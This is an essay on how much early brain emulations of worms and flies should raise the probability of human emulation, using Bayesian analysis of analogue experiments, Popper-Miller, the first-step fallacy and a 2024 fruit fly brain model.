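Hawking's calculation traces the radiation back to wavelengths so short that the theory behind the calculation should no longer apply. The calculation for fluids has a similar weakness, because it traces sound back to wavelengths shorter than the gaps between molecules. Both therefore assume (X) that whatever happens at these scales makes no significant difference to the radiation.

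Dardashti and colleagues draw the argument as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow from one claim to another means that the first directly affects the probability of the second. Arrows run from X to M, the claim that Hawking's model describes black holes accurately, and from X to A, the claim that the matching model describes the fluid accurately. Another arrow runs from A to E, the laboratory evidence. No arrow connects A directly to M, so once we know whether X is true, learning whether A is true doesn't change the probability of M.

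Their first theorem is that the laboratory evidence makes Hawking's model more probable if four conditions hold:

- X is neither certainly true nor certainly false
- M is more probable if X is true than if it is false
- A is more probable if X is true than if it is false
- E is more probable if A is true than if it is false

The size of the increase is

P(M | E) − P(M) = [P(M | X) − P(M | not-X)] × [P(A | X) − P(A | not-X)] × [P(E | A) − P(E | not-A)] × P(X) × P(not-X) / P(E)

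This is the product identity with its second factor written out. If any of the three differences in square brackets is zero, the experiment provides no evidence about black holes.

The matching equations don't appear in the formula. If the two systems had no uncertain assumption in common, an experiment on one would provide no evidence about the other, even if their equations had identical form. Any two physical systems share some assumptions, such as the number of dimensions of space, but physicists are already so sure of these that an experiment can hardly make them surer. A calculation that Unruh and Ralf Schützhold published in 2005 connects the fluid to the black hole. They found that under certain conditions, a wide range of unknown short-wavelength effects would barely change the radiation in either system. Dardashti and colleagues call this a universality argument.

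Their second theorem covers experiments on several different fluids and materials. Each success makes Hawking's model more probable, but the total increase can never exceed

P(not-X) × [P(M | X) − P(M | not-X)]

Even an unlimited number of successes can only make X certain. In one numerical example, each success is 1.9 times as likely if X is true as if it is false, and three or four successes provide most of the possible gain when P(X) starts above one half.

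For the worm and the human, the limit is 0.6 × 0.28, or 16.8 percentage points, so successes with small brains could raise the probability of a human emulation from 13.2 per cent to at most 30 per cent. The next table shows how quickly the probability would approach 30 per cent if researchers emulated one animal after another and each success were four times as likely if X is true as if X is false. The last column is for a sceptic who starts by giving X a 5 per cent chance.

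| Animals emulated | P(H) if P(X) starts at 40% | P(H) if P(X) starts at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 22.4% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 27.6% | 14.8% |
| 3 | 29.4% | 23.6% |
| 4 | 29.8% | 28.1% |

Someone who starts at 40 per cent learns most from the first animal and almost nothing from the fourth, while the sceptic learns most from the third. The table is based on the assumption that X is the only thing the animals have in common with the human brain. But a mouse emulation would also show that people can handle a fairly large brain, so it could raise the probability of a human emulation above 30 per cent.

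The third theorem is about which analogue to choose. Physicists understand Bose–Einstein condensates better than superfluid helium-3, another candidate. Dardashti and colleagues conclude that, other things being equal, physicists would learn more about black holes from the helium experiment, because success in a well-understood system is less surprising.

This conclusion needs qualifying because the proof applies only when P(X) is above one half, and it adds together the effects of three ways of becoming more confident in the model of the fluid. Those effects can work in opposite directions. In the original example, a worm emulation has a 44 per cent chance of success. Suppose new information raises this to 48 per cent, either because success is more likely if X is true (0.90 instead of 0.80) or because it is more likely if X is false (0.267 instead of 0.20). In the first case, a worm success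 would raise the probability of a successful human emulation by 9.8 percentage points, slightly more than the original 9.2. In the second, it would raise it by only 7.5. Success with a familiar system is therefore weaker evidence about the harder one if people expect the familiar system to work whether or not the shared assumption is true.

### The charge of circularity

In *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018) argue that the reasoning from fluids to black holes begs the question. To draw a conclusion about black holes, a physicist has to assume that Hawking's theoretical framework applies to them and that short-wavelength physics makes no difference there, which are the very points in doubt. Someone who generalises from one ordinary fluid to others can later test the others, but nobody can run such a test on a black hole.

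One reply is that Dardashti and colleagues give each claim a probability below 1 and show that the evidence raises it, rather than assuming that either claim is true. The experiments could also have failed. *Analogue Quantum Simulation* (2023) points out that future attempts to produce the radiation on other experimental platforms may fail, which would lower the probability of X.

A second reply is that ordinary experiments also rely on assumptions about untested systems. *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (2016) distinguishes internal validity, which means that the experimenter is really learning about the system being tested, from external validity, which means that the result applies to the wider class of systems of interest. Dardashti and colleagues give the example of geophysicists who squeeze and heat small samples of iron to find out how well the Earth's core conducts heat.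 The geophysicists have never tested the core itself, so they need a separate argument that their samples represent it.

These replies don't dispose of the objection, because the network treats X as a single claim that is true of both systems or false of both. That is a strong assumption, for brains as well as for black holes. Wiring plus generic cell properties might be enough for a worm and not for a human. Suppose that the claim about worms has a 40 per cent chance of being true, and that the claim about humans has a 70 per cent chance if the claim about worms is true and a 20 per cent chance if it is false. The claim about humans then also has a 40 per cent chance overall, and the update has three factors:

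0.28 × (0.70 − 0.20) × 0.327 = 0.046

A worm success now raises the probability of a human emulation from 13.2 to 17.8 per cent, half the original increase. If the two claims were independent, the middle factor would be zero and a worm success would provide no evidence about human emulation. No experiment on worms alone can measure the middle factor. Neuroscientists are in a better position than physicists who study black holes, because they can study living human brain tissue that surgeons have removed from patients, while physicists cannot take a sample of a black hole.

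In *What is so special about analogue simulations?*, Nappo and Cangiotti (2022) agree that experiments on fluids can provide some evidence about black holes, but think that Dardashti and colleagues overrate the universality argument. Unruh and Schützhold's result holds only under certain conditions, and nobody knows whether black holes meet them. Unruh and Schützhold themselves found exceptions that didn't look artificial. Nappo and Cangiotti therefore see no good reason to put P(X) above one half, and say that a much lower value would make the update much smaller.

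A success raises P(X) only slightly when P(X) starts very low, but the rise is also smaller when P(X) starts high. If a success is four times as likely when X is true as when it is false, the rise is largest when P(X) starts at one third. In the original worm example, the probability of success in humans rises by 9.3 points if P(X) starts at one third, by 3.5 points if it starts at 5 per cent, and by 4 points if it starts at 80 per cent.

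### Known resemblances and new results

People often support an inference from worms to humans by pointing out that their neurons are alike in many ways. Paul Bartha explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) why it is hard to treat such a resemblance as evidence. Biologists already know about it, so their present probability for human emulation already reflects it, and learning it again can't change that probability. Bartha suggests that an analogy can instead help to set the prior, by showing that a new hypothesis deserves serious attention. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, quoted in Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy*, suspected that scientists almost always use analogies this way.

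A successful worm emulation would be new evidence, so this objection doesn't apply to it. Dardashti and colleagues make the same point about experiments on fluids, and Bartha accepts it in his encyclopedia entry. But the objection is still a reason not to count a resemblance twice. The similarity between worm and human neurons is a reason to think that what is enough for one is probably enough for the other, so it has already helped to set the numbers. A forecaster who moves from 13 to 22 per cent after a worm success, and then goes higher because worm neurons are like ours, has counted that similarity twice.

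The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in the 1960s that a good scientific analogy must meet three conditions. The two systems must share observable features, which she called a material analogy. Those features must be causally related to the one the scientist wants to predict. And the systems must not be known to differ in any essential way. Dumb holes seem to fail the first condition. Dardashti and colleagues accept that a fluid and a black hole share no relevant physical property, but reply that the universality argument connects them. Nappo and Cangiotti instead argue that inferences from fluids to black holes are material analogies, like those from mice to humans.

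Bartha thinks Hesse's conditions are too strict. The first would rule out analogies in mathematics, where nothing is observable. The second would rule out Benjamin Franklin's reasoning in 1749. Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and predicted that metal points would attract lightning too, though he knew of no causal connection between those properties and attraction to metal points.

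A closer overall resemblance does not always make an analogy stronger. Bartha describes an argument that simple organisms might live on Mars, since microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was. But cold makes life harder, so the microbes are a better reason to expect life on ancient Mars than on Mars today.

A worm and a human easily meet Hesse's first condition, since both have neurons that communicate through synapses. The third condition is harder to check, because they also differ in many ways and nobody knows which differences matter. Pietsch proposes that an analogy supports a prediction when the differences between the two systems are causally irrelevant to what is being predicted. To apply this test to emulation, researchers would need to know which features of human brains are irrelevant to emulating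 them, and they might not be able to learn this without emulating a human brain.

### The extrapolator's circle

Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks raised this problem about animal experiments in *Brute Science* (1996). They argued that a researcher who wants to predict a drug's effect on people from its effect on mice has to know that mice and people don't differ in any way that would change the result. They expected such differences to be common, because evolution has shaped each species separately. But if the researcher can learn this only by studying the drug in people, the mice are unnecessary. Daniel Steel named this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

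Steel argues that researchers can compare two mechanisms without knowing everything about both. They first work out, step by step, how a cause produces its effect in the animal. Then they compare the animal with humans only at the steps where the two are likely to differ in a way that matters. They can often skip the early steps, because an early difference that affects the outcome will usually show up at a later step.

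One of his examples is aflatoxin B1, a poison from moulds that grow on grain and nuts. It causes liver cancer in rats at low doses, but mice are highly resistant. Enzymes in the liver turn the poison into a reactive form that damages DNA, unless other enzymes neutralise it first. Toxicologists compared these steps in rats, mice and humans, and found that humans were more like rats. This gave them good reason to rely on the results from rats rather than mice, without deliberately giving people the poison.

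Researchers with a working worm emulation could do something similar. Once they knew which details the model needs, they could check whether those details differ in human tissue. They could test, for example, whether human neurons of one type behave similarly enough for one set of standard values to describe them all. This would be easier than emulating a human brain and would provide evidence about the middle factor in the three-part product. If that factor rose from 0.5 to 0.8 while the claim about humans still had a 40 per cent chance overall, success with the worm would raise the probability of a human emulation to 20.5 per cent instead of 17.8.

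Steel's method works less well when researchers don't know where worm and human brains are likely to differ. Human brains may depend on some process that makes no difference in worms, and a comparison that starts from the worm's mechanism could miss it. The method also requires researchers to understand why the worm model works. If they had just adjusted the model until it moved like a worm, they would have no list of steps to compare with a human brain.

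## Does a success say anything about the steps that remain?

If human emulation doesn't depend on worm emulation, success with a worm can raise the probability of human emulation only by revealing something, such as whether wiring plus generic cell properties is enough. Many people instead picture the work as a ladder, where emulating each animal prepares researchers for the next. On that view, every success raises the probability of human emulation, even if it reveals nothing about the harder animals.

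Suppose researchers must emulate a worm, a fly, a mouse, and a human, in that order. For illustration, a forecaster gives the worm a 0.8 chance of success. The forecaster then gives the fly 0.7, the mouse 0.4, and the human 0.5, each assuming the previous step has succeeded.

| Latest success | Chances still to multiply | Probability of a human emulation | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 11.2% | |
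| Worm | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 14% | 1.25 |
| Fly | 0.4 × 0.5 | 20% | 1.43 |
| Mouse | 0.5 | 50% | 2.5 |

Each success divides the probability of success with a human by the chance of that step, which is the largest increase Bayes' rule allows. Success with the mouse adds the most, 30 percentage points, because it is the least likely of the three animal steps. Success with the worm adds fewer than 3.

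The forecaster never changes their opinion of the remaining steps. After the worm success, they still give the fly a chance of 0.7, the mouse 0.4 and the human 0.5. A human emulation has become more probable only because one fewer step can fail. This is *crossing off* a step, as distinct from *learning* about the remaining steps, which means changing one's mind about how hard they are.

A traveller has to catch three trains, each of which runs on time on 80 per cent of days. If their delays are unrelated, all three will be on time on 51 per cent of days. Once the first train has arrived on time, the chance for the whole journey rises to 64 per cent, but only because there are two trains left that could be late. Each of those still has an 80 per cent chance of being on time. If most delays come from storms that affect the whole region, however, a punctual first train also suggests that there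 is no storm, so the other two are more likely to be on time.

### A ladder on which people learn

To add learning to the emulation ladder, suppose the forecaster doesn't know how hard brains are to model. The forecaster thinks brains are equally likely to be forgiving, meaning that approximate models work fairly well in every animal, or unforgiving.

| Step | Chance if brains are forgiving | Chance if they are unforgiving | Average |
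|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Fly | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Mouse | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Human | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The averages are the same as the chances on the first ladder, but the results differ. The next table includes the chance of the last step alone, which is the chance that researchers would succeed in emulating a human if someone gave them a finished mouse emulation.

| Latest success | Human, first ladder | Brains are forgiving | Last step on its own | Human, second ladder |
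|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 50% | 50% | 18.1% |
| Worm | 14% | 56% | 52.5% | 22.6% |
| Fly | 20% | 70% | 57.9% | 31.1% |
| Mouse | 50% | 87% | 65% | 65% |

On the second ladder, each success makes it more likely that brains are forgiving, which raises the probability of success with every remaining animal. The probability of reaching the human step also starts higher, at 18.1 per cent, because successes on this ladder tend to occur together. A forecaster who multiplied the average probabilities of the individual steps would get 11.2 per cent, which is too low.

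Success with the worm multiplies the probability of success with a human by 1.25 on both ladders, because the worm's probability of success beforehand is 0.8 on both. A reader therefore can't tell from the size of the update whether a forecaster has learned anything about human brains or has only removed the worm from the list of remaining steps.

If a stranger gave researchers a finished worm emulation and told them nothing about how hard it was to make, the probability of a human emulation on the second ladder would rise from 18.1 to 20.4 per cent, by crossing off alone. If the researchers built the worm emulation themselves, the probability would rise to 22.6 per cent, so about half of that rise comes from learning. For the mouse, crossing off accounts for 27 percentage points and learning for only 7.

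A success can also reveal discouraging information about the steps that remain. In the first ladder, suppose the team behind the worm explains that it succeeded only by recording from every neuron in a transparent animal, which nobody can do in a mouse. The forecaster lowers the mouse's chance from 0.4 to 0.36. The human probability still rises, from 11.2 to 12.6 per cent, because completing the worm step raises it by more than the lower estimate for the mouse reduces it. Someone who watched only the human probability would mistake the announcement for good news about large brains.

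### Popper and Miller's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper argued for more than fifty years that evidence never gives people reason to expect anything beyond the evidence itself. If he was right, nobody can learn anything about the remaining steps from a success with a worm, and the whole update comes from crossing off the steps already completed.

One of his arguments concerns rival generalisations. Masrani (2021), in *Proof of the impossibility of probabilistic induction*, illustrates it with the hypotheses that all swans are white and that all swans are violet except in Austria, where they are white. Both predict with certainty that Austrian swans will be white. Seeing white swans in Austria therefore multiplies the probability of each by the same factor, so the ratio between their probabilities doesn't change. Masrani concludes that probability theory can't favour sensible generalisations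 over absurd ones.

Popper called the result "shattering", according to *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026). He applied it to Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which he thought fitted the evidence available in 1917 equally well. Any preference between them at that time would have had to come from prior beliefs.

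The same thing happens on the emulation ladder. Success with the worm raises the probability that researchers will emulate all four animals from 11.2 to 14 per cent. It also raises the probability that they will emulate the worm but fail with the fly, from 24 to 30 per cent. Both probabilities rise by a factor of 1.25, so the success supports the optimist and the pessimist equally.

This is correct, but the forecaster can still learn from a success. On the second ladder, the optimist's and the pessimist's hypotheses both made a worm success certain, so the success can't distinguish between them, and each again becomes 1.25 times as probable. But a worm success had a chance of 0.9 if brains are forgiving and 0.7 if they aren't, so the forecaster learns that brains are more likely to be forgiving.

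Popper and Miller (1983), in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, gave a more ambitious argument, which they published in the journal *Nature*. They split a hypothesis into two parts. With W for a worm success and H for a human one, H is logically equivalent to the combination of these two claims:

- H or W (at least one of the two succeeds)
- H or not-W (either the human succeeds or the worm fails)

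A worm success guarantees the first claim. Popper and Miller therefore regarded the second as everything in H that goes beyond the evidence. They proved that the evidence can never make this second claim more probable. The change is

P(H or not-W | W) − P(H or not-W) = −[1 − P(W)] × [1 − P(H | W)]

Neither bracket can be negative, so the change can't be positive. On the first ladder, a worm success raises the probability of the first claim by 20 points, from 80 to 100 per cent, and lowers the probability of the second by 17.2 points, from 31.2 to 14 per cent. The human probability rises by the difference, 2.8 points. Popper and Miller concluded that "all probabilistic support is purely deductive".

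The probability of the second claim, "Either the human succeeds or the worm fails", falls because a worm success rules out one of the ways it could be true. Before the result, there was a 20 per cent chance that the worm would fail, which would have made the claim true whatever happened to human emulation. The fall is not evidence about how hard a human brain is to emulate. On the second ladder, the probability of the same claim falls from 38.1 to 22.6 per cent, even though the forecaster has become more optimistic about every remaining step.

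Richard Jeffrey made a closely related objection in 1984. John Earman and Wesley Salmon explain it with an example in *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses* (1992). The hypothesis is that every object in a series has some property, and the evidence is that the first few have it. The part of the hypothesis that goes beyond this evidence is naturally the claim that all the later objects have the property, whereas Popper and Miller's second claim is that either every object has the property or at least one of the first few lacks it. For the ladder, the part that goes beyond success with the worm is naturally the claim that the fly, mouse and human steps will all succeed.

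Ellery Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, disputed the word "deductive" instead. He compared two cases with the same logical relations between hypothesis and evidence. In the first case, the evidence raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50 to 60 per cent, and in the second it lowers it from 70 to 60. The first part of the hypothesis, which the evidence guarantees, gains 30 points in the first case and 10 in the second. The second part loses 20 points in both. Eells argued that logic can't explain why the gains differ, because it is the same in both cases. Deduction explains why the first part ends at 100 per cent, but the size of the gain depends on its starting probability.

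Michael Dunn and Geoffrey Hellman showed in 1986 that dividing the hypothesis differently reverses the conclusion. As Earman and Salmon describe it, they separated the case where the hypothesis and the evidence are both true from the case where the hypothesis is true but the evidence is false. In Eells's first example, the probability of the first case rises from 30 to 60 per cent, and that of the second falls from 20 per cent to zero. The fall is now the deductive part, because the evidence rules out the second case, so the 30-point gain must come from something other than deduction. The hypothesis's overall rise of 10 points supports Popper or his opponents, depending on how one divides the hypothesis.

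The philosopher Donald Gillies defended Popper and Miller by treating any gain in the first part as deductive support. According to Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction*, Townsend replied in 1989 that any evidence would then deductively support almost any hypothesis, even one it refutes. The survey also quotes Howson and Franklin as saying that other philosophers have "almost uniformly rejected" Popper and Miller's account of what goes beyond the evidence. Popper and Miller challenged their critics to produce a better account.

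### Content cutting

Ken Gemes offers such an account in *Carnap-Confirmation, Content-Cutting, & Real Confirmation* (2007). He imagines a mother, June, whose daughters Laura and Sophie have both taken the bar exam. Her secretary remembers only that either Laura passed or Sophie failed. June is relieved, because the news makes it more likely that both passed.

Suppose each daughter had a 50 per cent chance of passing, independently of the other. The secretary's report raises the probability that both passed from 25 to 33 per cent. June has taken comfort from the report, but it should make her more worried about Sophie, because it lowers the probability that Sophie passed from 50 to 33 per cent.

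Gemes's solution is to ask how the evidence affects each part of a hypothesis, and he restricts what counts as a part. "Laura passed" is a part of "Laura and Sophie both passed", but "Laura passed or Sophie failed" isn't, because the hypothesis also implies something stronger about the same two facts. This restriction also excludes Popper and Miller's "H or not-W".

Evidence *cuts the content* of a hypothesis if it guarantees one of these parts. Evidence *really confirms* a hypothesis if it raises the probability of the whole and of every part. Gemes gives the example of rolling two dice, with the hypothesis that the first shows an even number and the second an odd one. Learning that the first die shows a six raises the probability of the hypothesis from 1/4 to 1/2, but the chance that the second die is odd stays at 1/2, so this evidence only cuts the content. Learning also that the second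 die shows a one, a three or a six raises the chance that it is odd to 2/3, so the two facts together really confirm the hypothesis.

The hypothesis that all four steps on the emulation ladder will succeed has four parts, one for each step. On the first ladder, success with the worm makes the worm part certain but doesn't change the probability of the other three. This is called content cutting. On the second ladder, success with the worm also raises the probability of the other three, so it really confirms the hypothesis.

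Gemes doesn't think logic can show which kind of case people face. He defines what it would mean for a black raven to support the claim that other ravens are black, but his definitions don't establish that it does. That depends on whether a person's beliefs link one raven to the next.

Earman and Salmon find the same issue behind another of Popper's arguments, that a universal law must have a probability of zero in an infinite universe. The argument rests on the assumption that the cases are independent, so that seeing one doesn't affect the probability of another. The first ladder rests on the same assumption about its steps. Popper replied that anyone who rejects independence must believe in something like a causal connection between the cases. Earman and Salmon answer that a link between the probabilities is enough. For example, heads on one toss of a bent coin doesn't cause heads on the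 next, but it is evidence about how the coin is bent.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how much someone who starts with no idea of the coin's bias can learn from such tosses. After n heads in a row, the chance that the next toss is heads is (n + 1)/(n + 2), and the chance that the next m tosses are all heads is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). One head raises the chance of another from 50 to 67 per cent, and the chance of three more from 25 to 40 per cent. If the coin were known to be fair, these chances would stay at 50 and 12.5 per cent.

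Each animal on the emulation ladder is harder to emulate than the last, so the steps differ from repeated tosses of a coin. But the coin example still shows that both kinds of forecaster can obey the rules of probability. Whether success with a worm should change a forecast about a human brain is a factual question about how much the difficulties of the two have in common.

### The first-step fallacy

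Several critics have argued that people can learn almost nothing about later steps from early successes in artificial intelligence. Their first example was machine translation. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated Russian into English. According to Asia Times, it translated 60 sentences in front of witnesses, one every six or seven seconds, and the press covered the demonstration widely. Sponsors came to expect good translation within a few years.

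The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the first person to hold a research post in machine translation, came to think this hope was an illusion. Bar-Hillel (1960) recalled that early results had convinced many of his colleagues that "a working system is just around the corner". They had solved many problems quickly, and an expert reader could often make sense of the output, but they hadn't appreciated how far it was from high-quality translation. If a computer could produce rough but readable sentences whether or not good translation was within reach, those sentences were poor evidence that it was.

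Bar-Hillel used the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a story about a child looking for a toy box, to illustrate the remaining difficulty. A reader knows the pen must be a playpen, because toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens. No dictionary or program of the time gave a computer that knowledge. When colleagues suggested supplying it, Bar-Hillel replied that the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, which he dismissed as fantasy.

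Bar-Hillel's argument was about the demanding goal of translation that was both fully automatic and of high quality. Macklovitch (1995) points out that a single ambiguous word like "pen" is enough to keep translation from being fully automatic, since a person then has to step in. People and machines could still cooperate usefully. Bar-Hillel also left room for better machines. In a passage that Nirenburg (1995) quotes, he said that a machine without understanding would stop wherever translation required understanding, but that the situation "might change in the not too distant future".

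The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of artificial intelligence since the 1960s, made the argument much more general. In a 2012 history, he credited Bar-Hillel with identifying the "first step fallacy" of treating limited early success as a valid basis for predicting the success of a whole project. Climbing a hill is no assurance of reaching the sky by carrying on. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the claims of AI researchers to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

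Hubert Dreyfus thought the obstacle between the early programs and real intelligence was common sense, the vast everyday knowledge that people use without noticing. His 1998 lecture, *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, was subtitled "The Commonsense Knowledge Problem". A reviewer of one of his earlier books wrote in The New York Review of Books that Dreyfus rejected the belief that moving from simple to complex is just moving from less to more.

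The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell restated the fallacy in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) as the mistake of thinking that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Her examples of successes that were narrower than they looked included chess programs, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. In a forum post, *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, a reviewer agreed that the fallacy is real but thought Mitchell had overlooked how far narrow successes carry over to other problems. Techniques that worked for chess, for example, also worked for other problems that involve searching through possible moves. The reviewer also considered GPT-3 far more general than a chess program.

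### Does the fallacy rule out a modest update?

The examples of the hill and the monkey show that a first success does not guarantee the last one. A forecaster who raises a probability from 11 to 14 per cent after a first success is not assuming such a guarantee, and can agree with everything Dreyfus said about hills.

The monkey is also a special case. Nearly every monkey can climb a tree, so its success was expected, and an expected success can hardly change a probability. Climbing trees also has almost nothing to do with the difficulties of space travel. The comparison shows that some first steps are worthless as evidence, but not that the 1954 demonstration was one of them or that a worm emulation would be.

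Dreyfus's more serious point is that an unnoticed obstacle may lie ahead. Suppose a first success would raise the chance of final success from 20 to 40 per cent if there were no such obstacle. Now suppose there is a 90 per cent chance of an obstacle that would stop the project, and that the first success is no evidence either way about it. The chance of final success then rises from 2 to 4 per cent. Possible hidden obstacles are therefore a reason to start with a low probability, and they reduce the rise from 20 percentage points to 2, but the first success still doubles the probability.

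Success with a simpler system leaves the probability of success with a harder one unchanged only if some obstacle is certain to block the harder one, or if the steps are completely unconnected. Dreyfus came close to claiming that there was such an obstacle. He wrote that there was no reason to think AI was even possible, in which case talk of gradual progress towards it would make no sense. The claim that an obstacle is certain needs its own argument, because it doesn't follow from the fact that one step can succeed without another succeeding.

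Dreyfus's use of history is also hard to reconcile with a complete refusal to update. According to the reviewer in The New York Review of Books, he began with the record of AI research, in which small successes had repeatedly led to grand predictions, then diminishing returns and finally silence. He took this pattern as support for his view that the research would fail. But if stalling after a first success lowers the probability of eventual success, continuing to advance must raise it. Dreyfus could still say that a first success alone was weak evidence, since so many programmes had stalled after one.

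The reviewer also suggested that even if human understanding is too interconnected for a machine to reproduce in pieces, a machine might still adequately simulate the intelligent activity of some simpler organism. The reviewer thought Dreyfus's argument, which concerned the human world as a whole, couldn't rule this out. Someone who accepted that argument could therefore watch researchers emulate a worm and remain just as doubtful about humans. That person would give the early steps on the ladder a high chance of success and the last one a very low chance.

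### What happened to the common-sense obstacle

The obstacle that Dreyfus named can be overcome. Leading language models now routinely and correctly interpret sentences like Bar-Hillel's about the pen and answer most everyday questions that call for common sense.

Models still make mistakes that people seldom do. A model may answer a question correctly, then get it wrong on another try or when the question is reworded.

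Such lapses matter for a target like Bar-Hillel's, because a single mistake can be enough to miss it. Suppose a document contains 20 sentences that require common sense, and a model understands each correctly 97 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, it will get through the document without a mistake only 54 per cent of the time. The models of 2026 have much of the everyday knowledge that Dreyfus thought machines would lack, but they don't yet use it with complete reliability.

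The success came from different methods than the ones Hubert Dreyfus criticised most. Dreyfus and Dreyfus described two schools of AI that began in the 1950s. One used logic and treated minds and computers as systems that manipulate symbols by rules. The other used statistics and took the brain as its model. The early programs whose promise Hubert Dreyfus disputed came mainly from the first school, whose researchers tried to write knowledge down as explicit facts and rules. Today's language models descend from the second school. They are artificial neural networks trained on enormous quantities of text, which gave them something like the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel thought nobody could supply.

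Dreyfus was therefore right that success with hand-written rules was weak evidence that more rules would produce common sense, but wrong to conclude that there was no reason to believe in progress at all. His defenders can't say that he simply preferred neural networks, because he also doubted that a neural network would generalise as people do unless it had a body and needs like ours. Language models acquired a great deal of common sense without a body or such needs.

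The optimists of the 1950s predicted poorly how and when machines would learn to translate well, but did better on whether they ever would. A forecaster who took the 1954 demonstration as slight evidence that computers would one day produce good translations ended up closer to the truth than one who ignored it. This doesn't prove that the demonstration was good evidence, because neural networks might have learned to translate just as well if it had failed. A single outcome can't show how closely the demonstration's success was connected to the later success.

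GPT-3 is a harder case for the sceptics because it was a step towards later successes. In 2021 Mitchell used it as an example of a success that people took to be more general than it was. But the models that now answer most common-sense questions correctly are, broadly, larger and more extensively trained networks of the same kind.

The two episodes suggest that a success crosses off a step only if the step is on the route people eventually take. When AI researchers moved from rules to neural networks, most of the steps they had completed with rules no longer counted toward the target. But anything they had learned about the target itself, such as how much translation a machine could do without understanding, remained useful.

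Unlike researchers working on either kind of AI, those emulating a brain wouldn't have to write down a person's common sense or train a machine to acquire it, because an accurate copy of the brain would already contain it. The obstacle Dreyfus named therefore doesn't block progress from emulating a worm to emulating a human, though some other unnoticed obstacle might.

How much a success with a worm should raise the forecast for human emulation depends on the methods used. Suppose a forecaster gives human emulation a 10 per cent chance, of which 4 points come from scaling up present methods and 6 from methods that nobody has yet invented. If a worm success doubles the chance that present methods will work and leaves the chance for the others unchanged, the total rises to 14 per cent. If the team relied on a technique that can't work in a large brain, the 4 points for present methods may not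 rise at all. The forecaster would then have to judge whether the worm work had revealed anything about brains that would help people using a different method.

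## When does a demonstration count as a success?

A worm emulation must be faithful to be strong evidence for X, the claim that wiring plus generic cell properties is enough. The public usually sees only a demonstration, such as a video of a simulated animal walking around and looking for food. If a team could make the same video without a faithful emulation, the video is much weaker evidence for X than a faithful emulation would be.

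Suppose a driving examiner tests learners in a car that stays in its lane and brakes for obstacles by itself. Good drivers pass 90 per cent of the time, and bad drivers pass 85 per cent. A learner who passes may be a good driver, but the pass gives the examiner hardly any more reason to think so.

Now suppose a demonstration has a 90 per cent chance of working if X is true and an 85 per cent chance if X is false. In the worm example, X is true in 400 of 1,000 possible futures. The demonstration works in 360 of those and in 510 of the 600 futures in which X is false. X is therefore true in 360 of the 870 futures in which the demonstration works, so a working demonstration raises the probability of X from 40 to 41 per cent. It raises the probability of a human emulation from 13.2 to 13.6 per cent, whereas a faithful worm emulation would raise it to 22.4 per cent.

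A failed demonstration would lower the probability of a human emulation to 10.6 per cent, although teams seldom post videos of their failures.

### The fly model of 2024

Several recent demonstrations with fruit flies build on *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024), which simulated 127,400 neurons of an adult fruit fly's brain. It used the same simple model, known as leaky integrate-and-fire, for every neuron. Incoming signals push a neuron's voltage up or down, and the voltage leaks back to its resting level of −52 millivolts. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage resets.

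Each connection's strength was proportional to its number of synapses in the connectome. Each neuron excited or inhibited other cells depending on which chemical it was predicted to release. Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one number themselves, the effect of a single synapse, which they set at 0.275 millivolts. The model is therefore close to a direct test of X, at least for the behaviours they studied.

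A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired in every simulation, but it fired in only 1 of 100 after they randomly shuffled the connection strengths. They had chosen the effect of a synapse so that sugar would drive MN9 strongly with the real wiring, which makes this contrast less impressive.

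Their next test could easily have failed. They simulated activating 106 types of neuron, one at a time, and recorded which ones made MN9 fire. Then they activated the same types in live flies that had been genetically modified so that light could switch on chosen neurons. Of the 11 types that made MN9 fire in the simulation, 10 made the live flies extend the proboscis. Of the other 95 types, 4 also had an effect in the live flies.

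The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. This overall score exaggerates what the model achieved, because only 14 types had an effect, and predicting no effect for every type would have been right about 92 of them, or 87 per cent. The model's 11 positive predictions are much better evidence. Ten of them were right, whereas 11 types chosen at random would on average include only one or two that had an effect.

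The model also made correct predictions that weren't obvious from the wiring alone. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that can trigger grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Only the first group strongly activated that neuron, both in the simulation and in recordings from live flies, though the synapse counts might suggest that both groups would.

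Shiu and colleagues compared 164 predictions with experiments and found that 91 per cent were correct, or 84 per cent excluding the screen of 106 cell types. Some of the errors have plausible explanations. Neurons in the model fire only when something activates them, so inhibiting a quiet neuron has no effect, whereas a real neuron may already be active. The model also leaves out neuropeptides, slower chemical signals that one of the wrongly predicted cell types seems to use.

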